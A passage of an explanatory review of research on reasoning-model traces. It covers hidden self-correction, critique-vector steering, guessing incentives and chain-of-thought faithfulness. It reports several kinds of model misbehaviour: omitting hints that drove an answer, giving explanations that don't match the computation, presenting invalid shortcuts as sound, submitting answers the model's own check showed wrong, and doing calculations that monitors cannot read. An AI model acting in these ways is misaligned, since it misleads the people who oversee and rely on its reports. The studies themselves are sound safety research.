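The larger models submitted the altered conclusion more often when it came with a justification. Even when R1-Distill-Qwen-32B explained before answering, it submitted the altered conclusion in 43% of cases on the science questions if GPT-4o-mini had written a plausible argument for it, compared with 17% without an argument. All these questions were multiple-choice, so the percentages may not carry over to mathematics problems with free-form answers.

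### Planting an error at the beginning

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism* plants an error at the start of a trace and has the model continue right after it. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Janet eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening adds 3 and 4 and gets 6. In the rest of the trace, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 subtracts 6 from 16 and concludes that Janet makes $20. In the reply, it adds 3 and 4 again, gets 7 and gives the right answer, $18, without mentioning that the trace was wrong.

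The paper calls this hidden self-correction. On GSM8K, the three distilled models corrected the error this way in 55% to 78% of all cases and corrected it in the trace in fewer than 6%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, hidden self-correction occurred in 41% to 58% of cases. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected the error in the trace in 43% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on MATH-500.

The models might have remembered the answers from training, because both problem sets are public. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers and settings. The distilled models still reached the right answer after a wrong trace in 69% to 72% of cases, so memory of the original answers does not explain the result.

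Another possibility is that the model ignores the trace and solves the problem again in the reply. The researchers tried several variations on GSM8K. The table shows how often a right reply followed a wrong trace:

| Variation | Qwen3-4B | R1-distilled, 8 billion | R1-distilled, 14 billion | R1-distilled, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model continues the trace | 20% | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| "Wait" added to the trace | 3% | 22% | 31% | 30% |
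| Trace closed right after the error | 81% | 67% | 78% | 80% |
| Question removed | 12% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Reply begins "Based on my thinking above" | 12% | 32% | 55% | 63% |

The rates fall after "Wait" because the models then correct more of the errors in the trace itself. The paper argues from the last two rows that the models don't simply ignore the trace. But a model can still solve the problem again when the question is removed. In the duck example, the 16 eggs, the 3 and 4 that Janet uses and the $2 price are all still in the trace, and the calculation needs nothing else. A model can also redo the addition when it is told to rely on the trace.

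When the researchers closed the trace right after the error, the model had to do the rest of the calculation in the reply. Each of the four models corrected the error most often in this condition, which fits the idea that the correction happens because the model recalculates. It may notice that the trace is wrong, or it may just write the correct sum when it gets to 3 + 4 again.

### The critique vector

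The researchers looked for a sign of error detection in the activations. They used 1,000 GSM8K training questions and compared two right replies to the same question, one after a correct trace and one after a trace with a planted error. At each layer ℓ of the network, they averaged the activations over all tokens of the reply and calculated the mean difference:

*v*_ℓ = (1/*N*) Σ_*q* [ *h*_ℓ(reply to *q* after a wrong trace) − *h*_ℓ(reply to *q* after a right trace) ]

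*N* is the number of questions, and *h*_ℓ is the averaged activations. The result is the critique vector. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of it to the activations at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*_ℓ

Suppose one activation averages 0.8 after wrong traces and 0.3 after right ones. The vector's value there is the difference, 0.5, so α = 1 raises that activation by 0.5 and α = −1 lowers it by 0.5. The researchers translated the vector into the words it makes more probable. These included "Wait", "but" and "however" for the 32-billion-parameter model, and "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" for Qwen3-4B.

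On GSM8K problems with planted errors, steering with α = 1 raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, while α = −1 lowered it to just over 50%. The vector also helped models find mistakes in other solutions. On ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first error, overall accuracy rose by about 2 to 2.5 points with α = 1 and fell by 1.5 to 4 points with α = −1. Steering with the activations for the word "wrong" had no such consistent effect.

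Gains on ordinary problems were small. On the 2024 AIME, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models each solved one more problem out of 30, and the other two solved no more than before. Qwen3-4B improved from 57.7% to 62.9% on GSM8K, but it solved 96% of these problems in the paper's comparison of unaltered traces, so the conditions must have differed a lot.

These results show that the vector affects how readily a model finds and corrects errors, but it is less clear whether the vector isolates a hidden ability to detect them. The two groups of replies followed different traces, and their activations could differ for that reason alone. To check, the researchers trained a probe to tell the two groups apart and applied it to replies that had failed to correct a planted error. It classified 64% to 68% of these as successful corrections, compared with about 99% of the replies that did correct the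 error. The probe therefore detects something about success, but it also seems to respond to the error in the trace.

A new probe scored 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K at distinguishing successful from failed corrections, where 0.5 is chance. However, the successful replies contain correct calculations and the failed ones contain mostly wrong ones, so the probe may have detected whether the reply was correct rather than how the model reached it.

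### Why the results differ

The altered endings often misled models, while models often overcame the planted openings. The position of the error doesn't explain much of this by itself, although it is the most obvious difference between the two. An uncorrected error at the beginning also leads to a wrong conclusion at the end, as the $20 in the trace about the ducks shows. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, most models usually rejected an altered ending on science questions when they could explain first.

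*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted flawed arguments at the start of the trace in twelve open-weight models, on seven kinds of task including mathematics. The conclusion then often changed without explanation. In the Qwen and R1 families, the change mostly happened between the trace and the reply, as in hidden self-correction. In the gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small, it mostly happened earlier, between the inserted argument and the model's own reasoning. The location of a correction therefore depends on the model as well as on the position of the error.

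How easily the model can redo the calculation probably matters more. A reply to the problem about the ducks includes 3 + 4, which almost any model will get right. The product of an eight-digit and a seven-digit number is much harder to recompute, and a single wrong digit in the middle doesn't look suspicious. The lower rate of hidden self-correction on MATH-500 also fits this explanation, as do the results on factual questions, where explaining first gave the larger models little protection against an altered conclusion. But the experiments also differ in their models and procedures, so this explanation remains tentative. A direct test would plant the same wrong result early in one copy of a trace and late in another, with both easy and hard calculations.

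Models probably corrected so many planted errors and so few of their own partly because their own errors are concentrated on problems where they tend to go wrong. Suppose a model makes a mistake 1% of the time on each of 90 easy problems and 90% of the time on each of 10 hard ones. If it solves every problem again from scratch in the reply, it will correct about 90% of errors planted across all 100 problems. But of the 9.9 wrong traces it would produce by itself, 9 are on the hard problems, and solving those again usually fails. It would correct only 18% of its own errors:

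(0.9 × 0.99 + 9 × 0.10) / 9.9 ≈ 0.18

The same ability can therefore produce very different correction rates, depending on the error. In the counting problem, for example, adding 33 and 20 again would correct a sum of 54 but would not reveal the overlooked overlap.

When a model's trace contains an error but the answer is right, the reason is usually visible in the text. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 such traces. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model explicitly repaired it. In seven, the error was in a side claim, and in another seven, a numerical or algebraic slip did not affect the requested conclusion. Only two traces had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer, and in both the model reached the right answer essentially by luck.

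### Wrong replies under repeated challenge

When a user disputes a right answer, a model can switch to a wrong one even though its trace still reaches the right conclusion. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged each answer from reasoning models eight times without giving any new evidence. Some challenges expressed doubt, such as "Are you sure?", and others suggested a wrong answer. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, when Qwen3-32B first changed a right answer to a wrong one, its trace still reached the right conclusion in about half of cases. With its reasoning mode switched off, its written explanation still supported the right answer in only 13% to 15% of cases.

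On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 25 problems, and in 8 of those (32%) the trace was still right. The researchers suggest that the rate is lower on GSM8K because the answer to a calculation is its last step, which leaves less room for the reply to differ from the trace.

In the multiple-choice cases where only the reply was wrong, the right option was usually still the most probable next token when the researchers probed for an answer directly after the trace. They tried to repair such replies by having the model rewrite them to match the trace's conclusion, but this lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on one set and 1.7 on the other. The traces often contained the user's wrong suggestion as well as the right answer, and the rewritten replies often adopted the suggestion.

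## What a model submits when it has not solved the problem

A model can run out of tokens or approaches to try before it has good support for any answer. Most tests still require an answer, so the model may submit a guess, a program it could not run, or a value that its own check showed to be wrong.

### Eleven attempts at one problem

In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki compares eleven attempts by the same model at a problem he wrote for Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. He does not name the model, but the attempts appear to be the runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that Epoch AI describes in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. One of those runs, in early 2026, was the first by any model to solve the problem.

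The problem is to find the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects, and the answer is a large integer. The official solution has seven steps. Each run started from scratch and used roughly 100,000 reasoning tokens or more.

All eleven runs began the same way. In the first 20% to 30% of its tokens, the model identified an algebraic structure and computed a key quantity, tried small cases by brute force, and worked out how two ways of counting the solutions were related. The runs then diverged into five strategies, and most runs used two or three of them:

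- expressing the count with tools from analytic number theory
- splitting the object into a product of simpler ones
- using the dimension of the parameter space to limit the possible values
- extrapolating from small cases
- sorting related objects into classes to find which ones meet the conditions

The table shows what the model submitted. A fully discovered step counts as 1 and a partly discovered one as 0.5.

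| Submission | Runs | Correct | Steps found, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that computes the answer | 6 | 1 | 2.5 to 4.5 in the wrong runs, 7 in the correct one |
| Numerical guess | 3 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Zero | 2 | 0 | 0.5 and 2.5 |

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model must submit a Python function that returns the answer within 30 seconds. The function can carry out a long calculation or just return a fixed number. Naskręcki reports that the model could not run its code for the parameter value in the question, so it had to submit its programs without seeing their final output.

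The three guesses were 6.8%, 6.5% and 6.4% too high. Their close agreement suggests that the runs shared an error, probably a wrong estimate of how many objects meet the conditions. Someone who saw only these numbers might take their agreement as a sign that they were nearly right. One was the closest of all the wrong answers, but the test accepts only the exact integer.

Both runs that submitted zero made the same conceptual error. The model found that one component of the answer was zero and concluded that no objects met the conditions. An invented example of this error would be to sum *x* + *x*² over the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, find that the *x* terms cancel, and conclude that there are no values to add up. There are still four values, and their squares add up to 10. One of the two runs was also the only unsuccessful run to find part of the cancellation in the last step of the official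 solution.

In the correct run, the model wrote that its result was "our best guess" and that it was not fully confident. It also expressed considerable doubt in the other ten runs, so discarding the uncertain answers would have discarded the correct one too.

The report covers a single problem, and Naskręcki wrote it with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Some of its conclusions don't match its tables. According to the report, runs with programs scored 5.7 times as high as runs without them, but this figure leaves out the correct run and one of the runs that scored zero. Over all eleven runs, the averages are 4.0 steps with programs and 1.0 without. The gap also doesn't show that writing code improves the reasoning, because a model that has worked out more of the problem is in a better position to write a program.

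The best models no longer have such a low success rate. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a corrected version of Tier 4.

### Answers taken from unfinished traces

Sometimes the recorded answer is a number that the model never chose. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026), a small ICLR workshop study, tested three open-weight models on 15 competition problems. The models were QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-14B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, all stored at 4 bits per parameter. The study limited each trace to 4,096 tokens, about a quarter of what QwQ-32B typically used on AIME problems in the tests by Lotfi and colleagues.

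Of the 45 traces, 33 hit the token limit and none of those gave a right answer, while 11 of the 12 that ended on their own were right. When a trace hit the limit, the grading program still extracted a number from it, usually an intermediate result. On one problem, two models were one step from the answer when they ran out of tokens, and the program recorded their intermediate results with a confidence of 1.0. Rathva attributes 8 of 11 errors to the token limit, apparently counting problems rather than traces. A benchmark that marks such answers wrong is partly measuring the limit, so Rathva recommends reporting whether each trace ended on its own.

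More tokens would not fix every error. On one problem, all three models made the same invalid step and answered 196 instead of 756. A vote among them would choose 196, and when QwQ-32B checked the distilled model's solution, it approved 196. Rathva counts these as completed traces, which conflicts with the finding that only one completed trace was wrong. It is therefore unclear how many of the three ended on their own.

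### Submitted numbers without a derivation

Even a finished trace may contain no derivation of the submitted number. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, studied this by asking 205 models to count the identical items in a long string. Models typically counted reliably up to some length, with a median of 50 items, and failed abruptly beyond it.

Dai and Fan classified 697 wrong traces with the help of a language model. In 434 of them (62%), the submitted number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. They also sorted all 697 by what went wrong:

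| What the model did | Traces |
|---|---|
| Counted again and again until it ran out of tokens | 140 |
| Wrote out its own list of items and stopped at a round number | 125 |
| Wrote out its own list and continued past the true end | 96 |
| Counted in groups but got the size of the last group wrong | 95 |
| Named a number first, then confirmed it with every check | 57 |
| Applied a valid formula to a quantity it had not measured | 56 |
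| Reached an answer that never appeared in the reply | 55 |
| Described a count without carrying it out | 47 |
| Made a faulty copy of the string and counted that | 26 |

One model had to count 37 items. In its trace, it mentioned multiple checks and gave the count as 36, but the trace contains no counting. Another model gave up its tally at 93 but still reached the correct answer, writing "I'll settle on 198 as my count". Dai and Fan think this model had an internal estimate that did not depend on the written tally.

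The 140 traces that ran out of tokens repeated nearly the same count over and over, and some reached the right number and then abandoned it. When Dai and Fan raised the limit from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens for 16 models that had run out, eight still ran out, on strings of only 40 to 100 items. These traces resemble the loops described earlier, but not all of their attempts are word-for-word repetitions.

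The 62% may be too high, because some providers show only a summary of the trace, and the hidden text could contain a derivation. The figure also may not apply to ordinary mathematics. Identical items give the model nothing to attach a running total to, whereas the steps of a solution usually produce distinct results that it can refer to later.

On harder questions, models that repeat themselves often stop and submit something. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the errors in wrong attempts by three open-weight models on a set of expert-level questions. The three models worked through OpenCode or ZeroClaw, two programs that let them use tools. The labelling model marked 36.8% of the wrong OpenCode attempts and 39.4% of the wrong ZeroClaw attempts as repetitive, but only 13.0% and 0%, respectively, as having exhausted their budget.

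### Submitting an answer after finding an error

A model can also find that its answer is wrong and submit it anyway. On one problem, whose correct answer was 797, QwQ-32B reached the token limit before finishing, and the grading program extracted 16,777,192 from its trace. Rathva reran the problem with a longer limit of 8,192 tokens. This time QwQ-32B arrived at 34, correctly showed that 34 was wrong, and then submitted it.

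This is a single case from one model on one problem, so it can't show how common the behavior is. On the same problem, the model distilled from R1 rejected its own candidate after a failed check. QwQ-32B had 505 tokens left when it finished, which was probably too few to find another answer. It may have submitted 34 because it had found no better answer.

Broader evidence comes from agents that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*. Language models marked the point where each agent first had a complete solution. The researchers recreated the agent's state at that point to test whether the solution was correct, then looked at what the agent did next.

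The agents checked 99.53% of these first solutions and detected 61.43% of the wrong ones. They repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected, and this rate ranged from 23.65% to 75.68% across agents. Out of 100 wrong first solutions, the agents would miss about 39, repair about 30, and find an error in the other 31 but still end with a wrong result. Those 31 are not all comparable to QwQ-32B's 34, because an agent may have attempted a repair and believed that it had worked.

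As in the earlier Bayes example, a rejection was much more informative than an approval. Solutions were wrong 92.65% of the time when a check found an error, but right only 51.52% of the time when it found none.

Checking still helped these agents. Their accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last, far more than reflection added in the mathematics traces Kang and colleagues studied. One likely reason is that an agent can run its program and see it fail, while a model rereading its own algebra gets no new information from outside. But the tasks and models also differed, and first answers in the mathematics study were right more often.

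### Why guessing pays

Epoch AI tells the model in its FrontierMath instructions that a correct answer scores 1 point and that a wrong answer or no answer scores 0. Under this rule, guessing cannot lower the model's score, even when the guess has only a 1% chance of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that many of the best-known benchmarks, including the mathematics sets MATH and Omni-MATH, give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

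A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right and *c* the number of points it loses for a wrong one. Then

expected score = *p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

Abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only if this is positive, which means

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

The table shows the result for a model that has a 30% chance of being right:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Minimum probability for answering | Expected score at 30% | Better choice |
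|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.30 | Answer |
| 0.25 | 20% | +0.125 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | Abstain |

In Naskręcki's case, one of eleven answers was right. A penalty of 0.1 points per wrong answer would have brought the total to zero (1 − 10 × 0.1), and with any larger penalty the model would have scored higher by submitting nothing. A penalty works best when a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but this model expressed doubt in every run, so withholding the answers it doubted would also have lost the correct one.

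In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models state falsehoods partly because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They propose changing how existing benchmarks are scored, because extra tests for hallucination would have little effect while the main leaderboards still reward guesses.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning can create the same incentive during training. Suppose a model produces 16 outputs for a very hard question. In eight it admits that it has no solution, and in the other eight it guesses, but only one guess is correct. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else, the formula for R1-Zero gives the correct guess an advantage of +3.87 and each of the other 15 outputs −0.26. The advantages add up to +2.07 for the eight guesses and −2.07 for the eight admissions. If we treat guessing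 and abstaining as two behaviors, training makes guessing more likely.

Training could instead give a small reward *b* for "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, answering is better when *p* is greater than *b*. This is the same rule as before, with *b* = *c*/(1 + *c*).

If the reward for abstaining is too high, a model can learn to give up on nearly every problem. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a reward for saying "I don't know". Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. By their rule, it should keep answering as long as its accuracy times the reward for a right answer is greater than the reward for abstaining. With 1 point for a right answer, a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" is therefore safe, but 0.8 could lead the model to abstain on nearly everything.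 None of their runs with a reward below this threshold collapsed into abstaining. Runs above it could still avoid collapse if the model's accuracy improved quickly enough.

### Whether newer models admit that they have no solution

The clearest example from 2026 of a system built to report that it has no solution is Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent. One part of the agent writes proofs and another checks them. Feng, Jung and colleagues ran two versions of it on ten unpublished research problems (*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, 2026). On four of the problems, neither version returned a solution. Sometimes the agent output "No solution found", and sometimes it produced nothing within the time limit.

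Both versions submitted proofs for the other six problems. Experts accepted four proofs from version A and five from version B, although they disagreed about one of B's. With one point for each accepted proof and a one-point deduction for each wrong one, A would have scored 4 − 2 = 2. Four more wrong proofs would have lowered its score to −2.

Another model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, did some of this filtering. The researchers gave it the agent's output and instructed it to look for flaws. It rejected one proof from version B, for a problem that now counts among the four without a solution.

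The researchers built Aletheia this way because experts have little time to check proofs. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solved problems in return for greater accuracy. On FrontierMath, where checking an answer takes almost no effort because a program does it, an uncertain guess like the one in Naskręcki's successful run can be well worth submitting.

A prompt can also directly ask the model to admit that it has not solved the problem. The prompt in *Discover and Prove* (2026), a system for proving theorems, forbids guessing and tells the model to say when it has only a partial solution. The model can follow this instruction only if it recognizes that its solution is incomplete.

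There is some evidence that training for reasoning makes models less likely to abstain without special instructions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 20 datasets on which reasoning training reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, though that average comes from only two pairs of models. The models also tended to invent missing information when they reasoned more. None of these works measures how often the strongest models of late 2026 admit, without such instructions, that they have not solved a mathematics problem.

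## Whether the trace is a true account of the computation

A reasoning trace reads like an account of how the model found its answer, but the text and the computation can come apart. A model may settle on an answer long before the trace ends, correct a mistake in the reply without mentioning it, or submit a number that none of its written steps produces. Whether a trace is a true account depends on three questions:

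- Does the answer depend on the trace, or would the model have given it anyway?
- Does the trace mention what influenced the answer?
- Do the steps form a valid derivation?

Dependence and omission are both matters of faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. Validity is a separate matter, as four possible traces for the counting problem show:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
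|---|---|---|
| Valid | The model works out 33 + 20 − 6 and so gets 47 | The model remembers 47 and then writes 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 |
| Invalid | The model overlooks the overlap and gets 53 by adding 33 and 20 | The model remembers 47 and then writes 33 + 20 − 5 = 47 |

A trace can accurately record a wrong calculation, such as one in which the model overlooks an overlap when counting. A model that remembers the answer from its training data can also write a correct derivation that played no part in producing it. The same text could come from a model that did use the derivation, so researchers can't tell which happened by reading the trace. They have to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

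### Text as working memory

The structure of the network is one reason to expect answers to depend on the trace, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues. The paper is about catching AI systems that plan to misbehave, but the argument applies to any long computation.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, for the current token and earlier ones. Lower layers therefore can't use a result that first appears near the top of the stack, even when they process later tokens. They can use it only if the model writes it as text, which then enters the bottom of the stack as input.

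The number of layers in a network limits how many sequential steps it can do without writing text. Suppose a network has 48 layers and each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step needs the previous result. After 48 steps, the network has to write down an intermediate result before it can continue. A calculation with 200 such steps takes five passes through the layers, with at least four written results in between. Reading more tokens doesn't raise the limit, because a path through the network crosses at most 48 layers unless it goes through a written token. A real step probably takes several layers, so a real network would have to write more often.

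The limit applies only to steps that must happen in sequence. In the counting problem, a network could work out the 33, the 20 and the 6 at the same time and then combine them, so a strong model might need no text. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. A model may write a long trace for an easy problem without needing it, and that trace is weaker evidence of how the model got the answer.

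Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its written reasoning as working memory, and that people can understand this reasoning by default. The structure of the network supports only the claim about memory, since a model could in principle use words with a private meaning. They consider this unlikely for current models, which learned to use language from human text, but warn that much more reinforcement learning on outcomes could weaken the habit of using words in their ordinary sense. They add that some of the relevant reasoning may never appear in the text, even on hard tasks.

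Models can now do more mathematics without writing out their steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), tests by the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The figure for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text and with some changes to network architecture. One model may therefore need to write out its steps on a competition problem that another can solve without doing so.

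### Which sentences the answer depends on

Even if a model's answer depends on its trace, it may not depend on every sentence. Bogdan and colleagues applied their resampling method to 20 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one right and one wrong for each of ten problems. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, changed the final answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. About 16% of sentences were plans and 14% were expressions of doubt, while 33% were calculations.

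Forced answering instead ranked calculations first on the same traces, because it misses plans that the model has not yet carried out. Resampling gives calculations little weight. Once the model has decided to convert a number to decimal, for example, it will almost certainly do the multiplication, so if researchers remove one line of it, the model writes that line again.

The trace on the number of binary digits in hexadecimal 66666 shows how sentences build on earlier ones. The model proposes checking its first answer, 20, by converting the number to decimal. It gets 419,430, computes ⌊log₂ 419,430⌋ + 1 = 19, and notes that the two answers disagree. It then rechecks the conversion and explains why 20 was wrong.

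To test whether these sentences influenced each other, the researchers blocked the network's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. Blocking attention to the decision to check had a marked effect on the sentence that notes the disagreement and on the later explanation. In this trace, the written doubt apparently influenced the later text, as a reader would assume.

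But blocking attention gives the network an unusual input, and the results agreed only loosely with resampling. The average correlation between the two methods was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The study also used only problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so one sentence could easily change the outcome. On a problem that the model always solves, removing any single sentence would change almost nothing, even if the model could not solve the problem without a trace. The repeated resampling by Macar and colleagues partly addresses this.

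### Hints that the trace leaves out

To test for omissions, researchers add an influence that they know about. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They then look only at the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer:

disclosure rate = switched answers whose trace mentions the hint / all switched answers

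In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the disclosure rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1, though *Lie to Me* (2026) cites it as 39% for both. *Lie to Me* ran similar tests on R1 and other models, and found a rate of 74.8% for R1. The two studies used different questions, hints and methods of detecting a mention. The detection method alone can make a large difference, since the rate across all the models in *Lie to Me* was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet judged the traces and 82.6% with an automatic method that relied partly on text patterns.

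Models disclosed hints much less often in their replies than in their traces:

| Model | Hint mentioned in the trace | Hint mentioned in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

These figures come from a keyword search that counts a passing mention as a disclosure, so they show only the rough size of the gap. Someone who sees only the reply would learn much less about the hint's influence than someone who can read the trace. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than ordinary models do.

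Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a model answers 47 to the counting problem, but switches to 53 when the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is 53. Its trace contains only the calculation 33 + 20 = 53. The hint may have made the model stop before it considered the overlap. If so, the written calculation did produce the 53, and the trace leaves out only why the model stopped there. Zaman and Srivastava call such a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful.

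Causal mediation analysis can test this by separating the hint's effect through the text from its effect around the text. In the simplest version, researchers combine each trace with each prompt:

effect through the trace = P(53 | no hint, trace written with the hint) − P(53 | no hint, original trace)

effect around the trace = P(53 | hint, original trace) − P(53 | no hint, original trace)

Suppose the model answers 53 with probability 0.10 when it has neither the hint nor the trace written under the hint's influence. The probability is 0.70 with only that trace and 0.25 with only the hint. The effect through the trace is then 0.60 and the effect that bypasses it is 0.15, so most of the influence passes through the written steps, although none of them mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints affect answers partly through the text.

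The researchers also reexamined traces that the usual test had labeled unfaithful, from three ordinary language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In every setting, at least 80% of the switched answers had traces that didn't mention the hint. When they replaced these traces with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% did in one. Some answers therefore depended on the trace, which the disclosure rate doesn't measure, though the trace may not have mentioned what caused the switch.

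Their other evidence is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* mentions the hint:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*. With the professor's hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 0.9 at *k* = 16. But a model that omits the hint from 87% of its traces would also score 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. The other two models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples hardly raised the score when the hint was a hidden label or a mark beside the suggested option.

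Traces can also omit influences that nobody planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the example the paper gives, it reasoned correctly about hemispheres. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those traces, it argued that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents.

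The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model did much worse on one version and its errors followed a general preference for yes or for no. By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode. In a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the models changed their argument while keeping the facts the same, so recalling different facts when a question is reworded doesn't seem to explain those cases.

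### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives a clear example of a valid but unfaithful explanation. It uses circuit tracing, a method for following how groups of activations influence each other inside a network, to show how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps.

The network used two paths at the same time. One estimated the sum. The other used only the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9, to compute the last digit of the sum, 5. The two results together determine the answer. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

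When asked how it got 95, the model described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, as taught in school. But the researchers did not find the network carrying a 1. The model had learned separately to add and to explain addition, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match its computation.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was not a reasoning model, and it gave this explanation after the answer. In a reasoning trace, a model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" has the 15 and the 1 in its input when it adds the tens, so the written method can become the one it uses. Even then, as the example shows, the model computes each small step, such as 6 + 9 = 15, in its activations, and the trace doesn't show how.

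### Shortcuts in hard mathematics problems

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for invalid steps that models present as sound. They used problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation

2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ*

has a solution in positive integers *a*, *b* and *c*. The answer is *n* = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any *n* of 2 or more. The trace contains no such examination.

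A proof would have been short. If *n* is 3 or more, the equation forces *b*, then *a*, then *c* to be even. Halving all three gives a smaller solution, to which the same argument applies, and positive integers can't decrease forever. For *n* = 2, the same argument works with divisibility by 3.

To find such shortcuts, the researchers selected 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the responses with a right answer. A language model identified the steps that led to the answer and answered eight questions about each one, including whether the step was clearly invalid and whether the response included any acknowledgement of this. A researcher reviewed every response the model flagged. The table also shows the share of responses flagged by a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and this share may include false alarms.

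| Model | Right answers checked | With a confirmed shortcut | Flagged by the newer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 (19%) | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 114 | 5 (4%) | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79 | 3 (4%) | 28% |
| R1 | 172 | 2 (1%) | 10% |
| Qwen 72B | 51 | 10 (20%) | 43% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 105 | 1 (1%) | 17% |

The paper's totals for some models vary. Qwen 72B's rate would be 24% using the paper's lower count of 41 right answers. Each developer's reasoning model had fewer shortcuts than its ordinary model, whichever judge the researchers used. The size of the difference is uncertain because there are so few confirmed cases.

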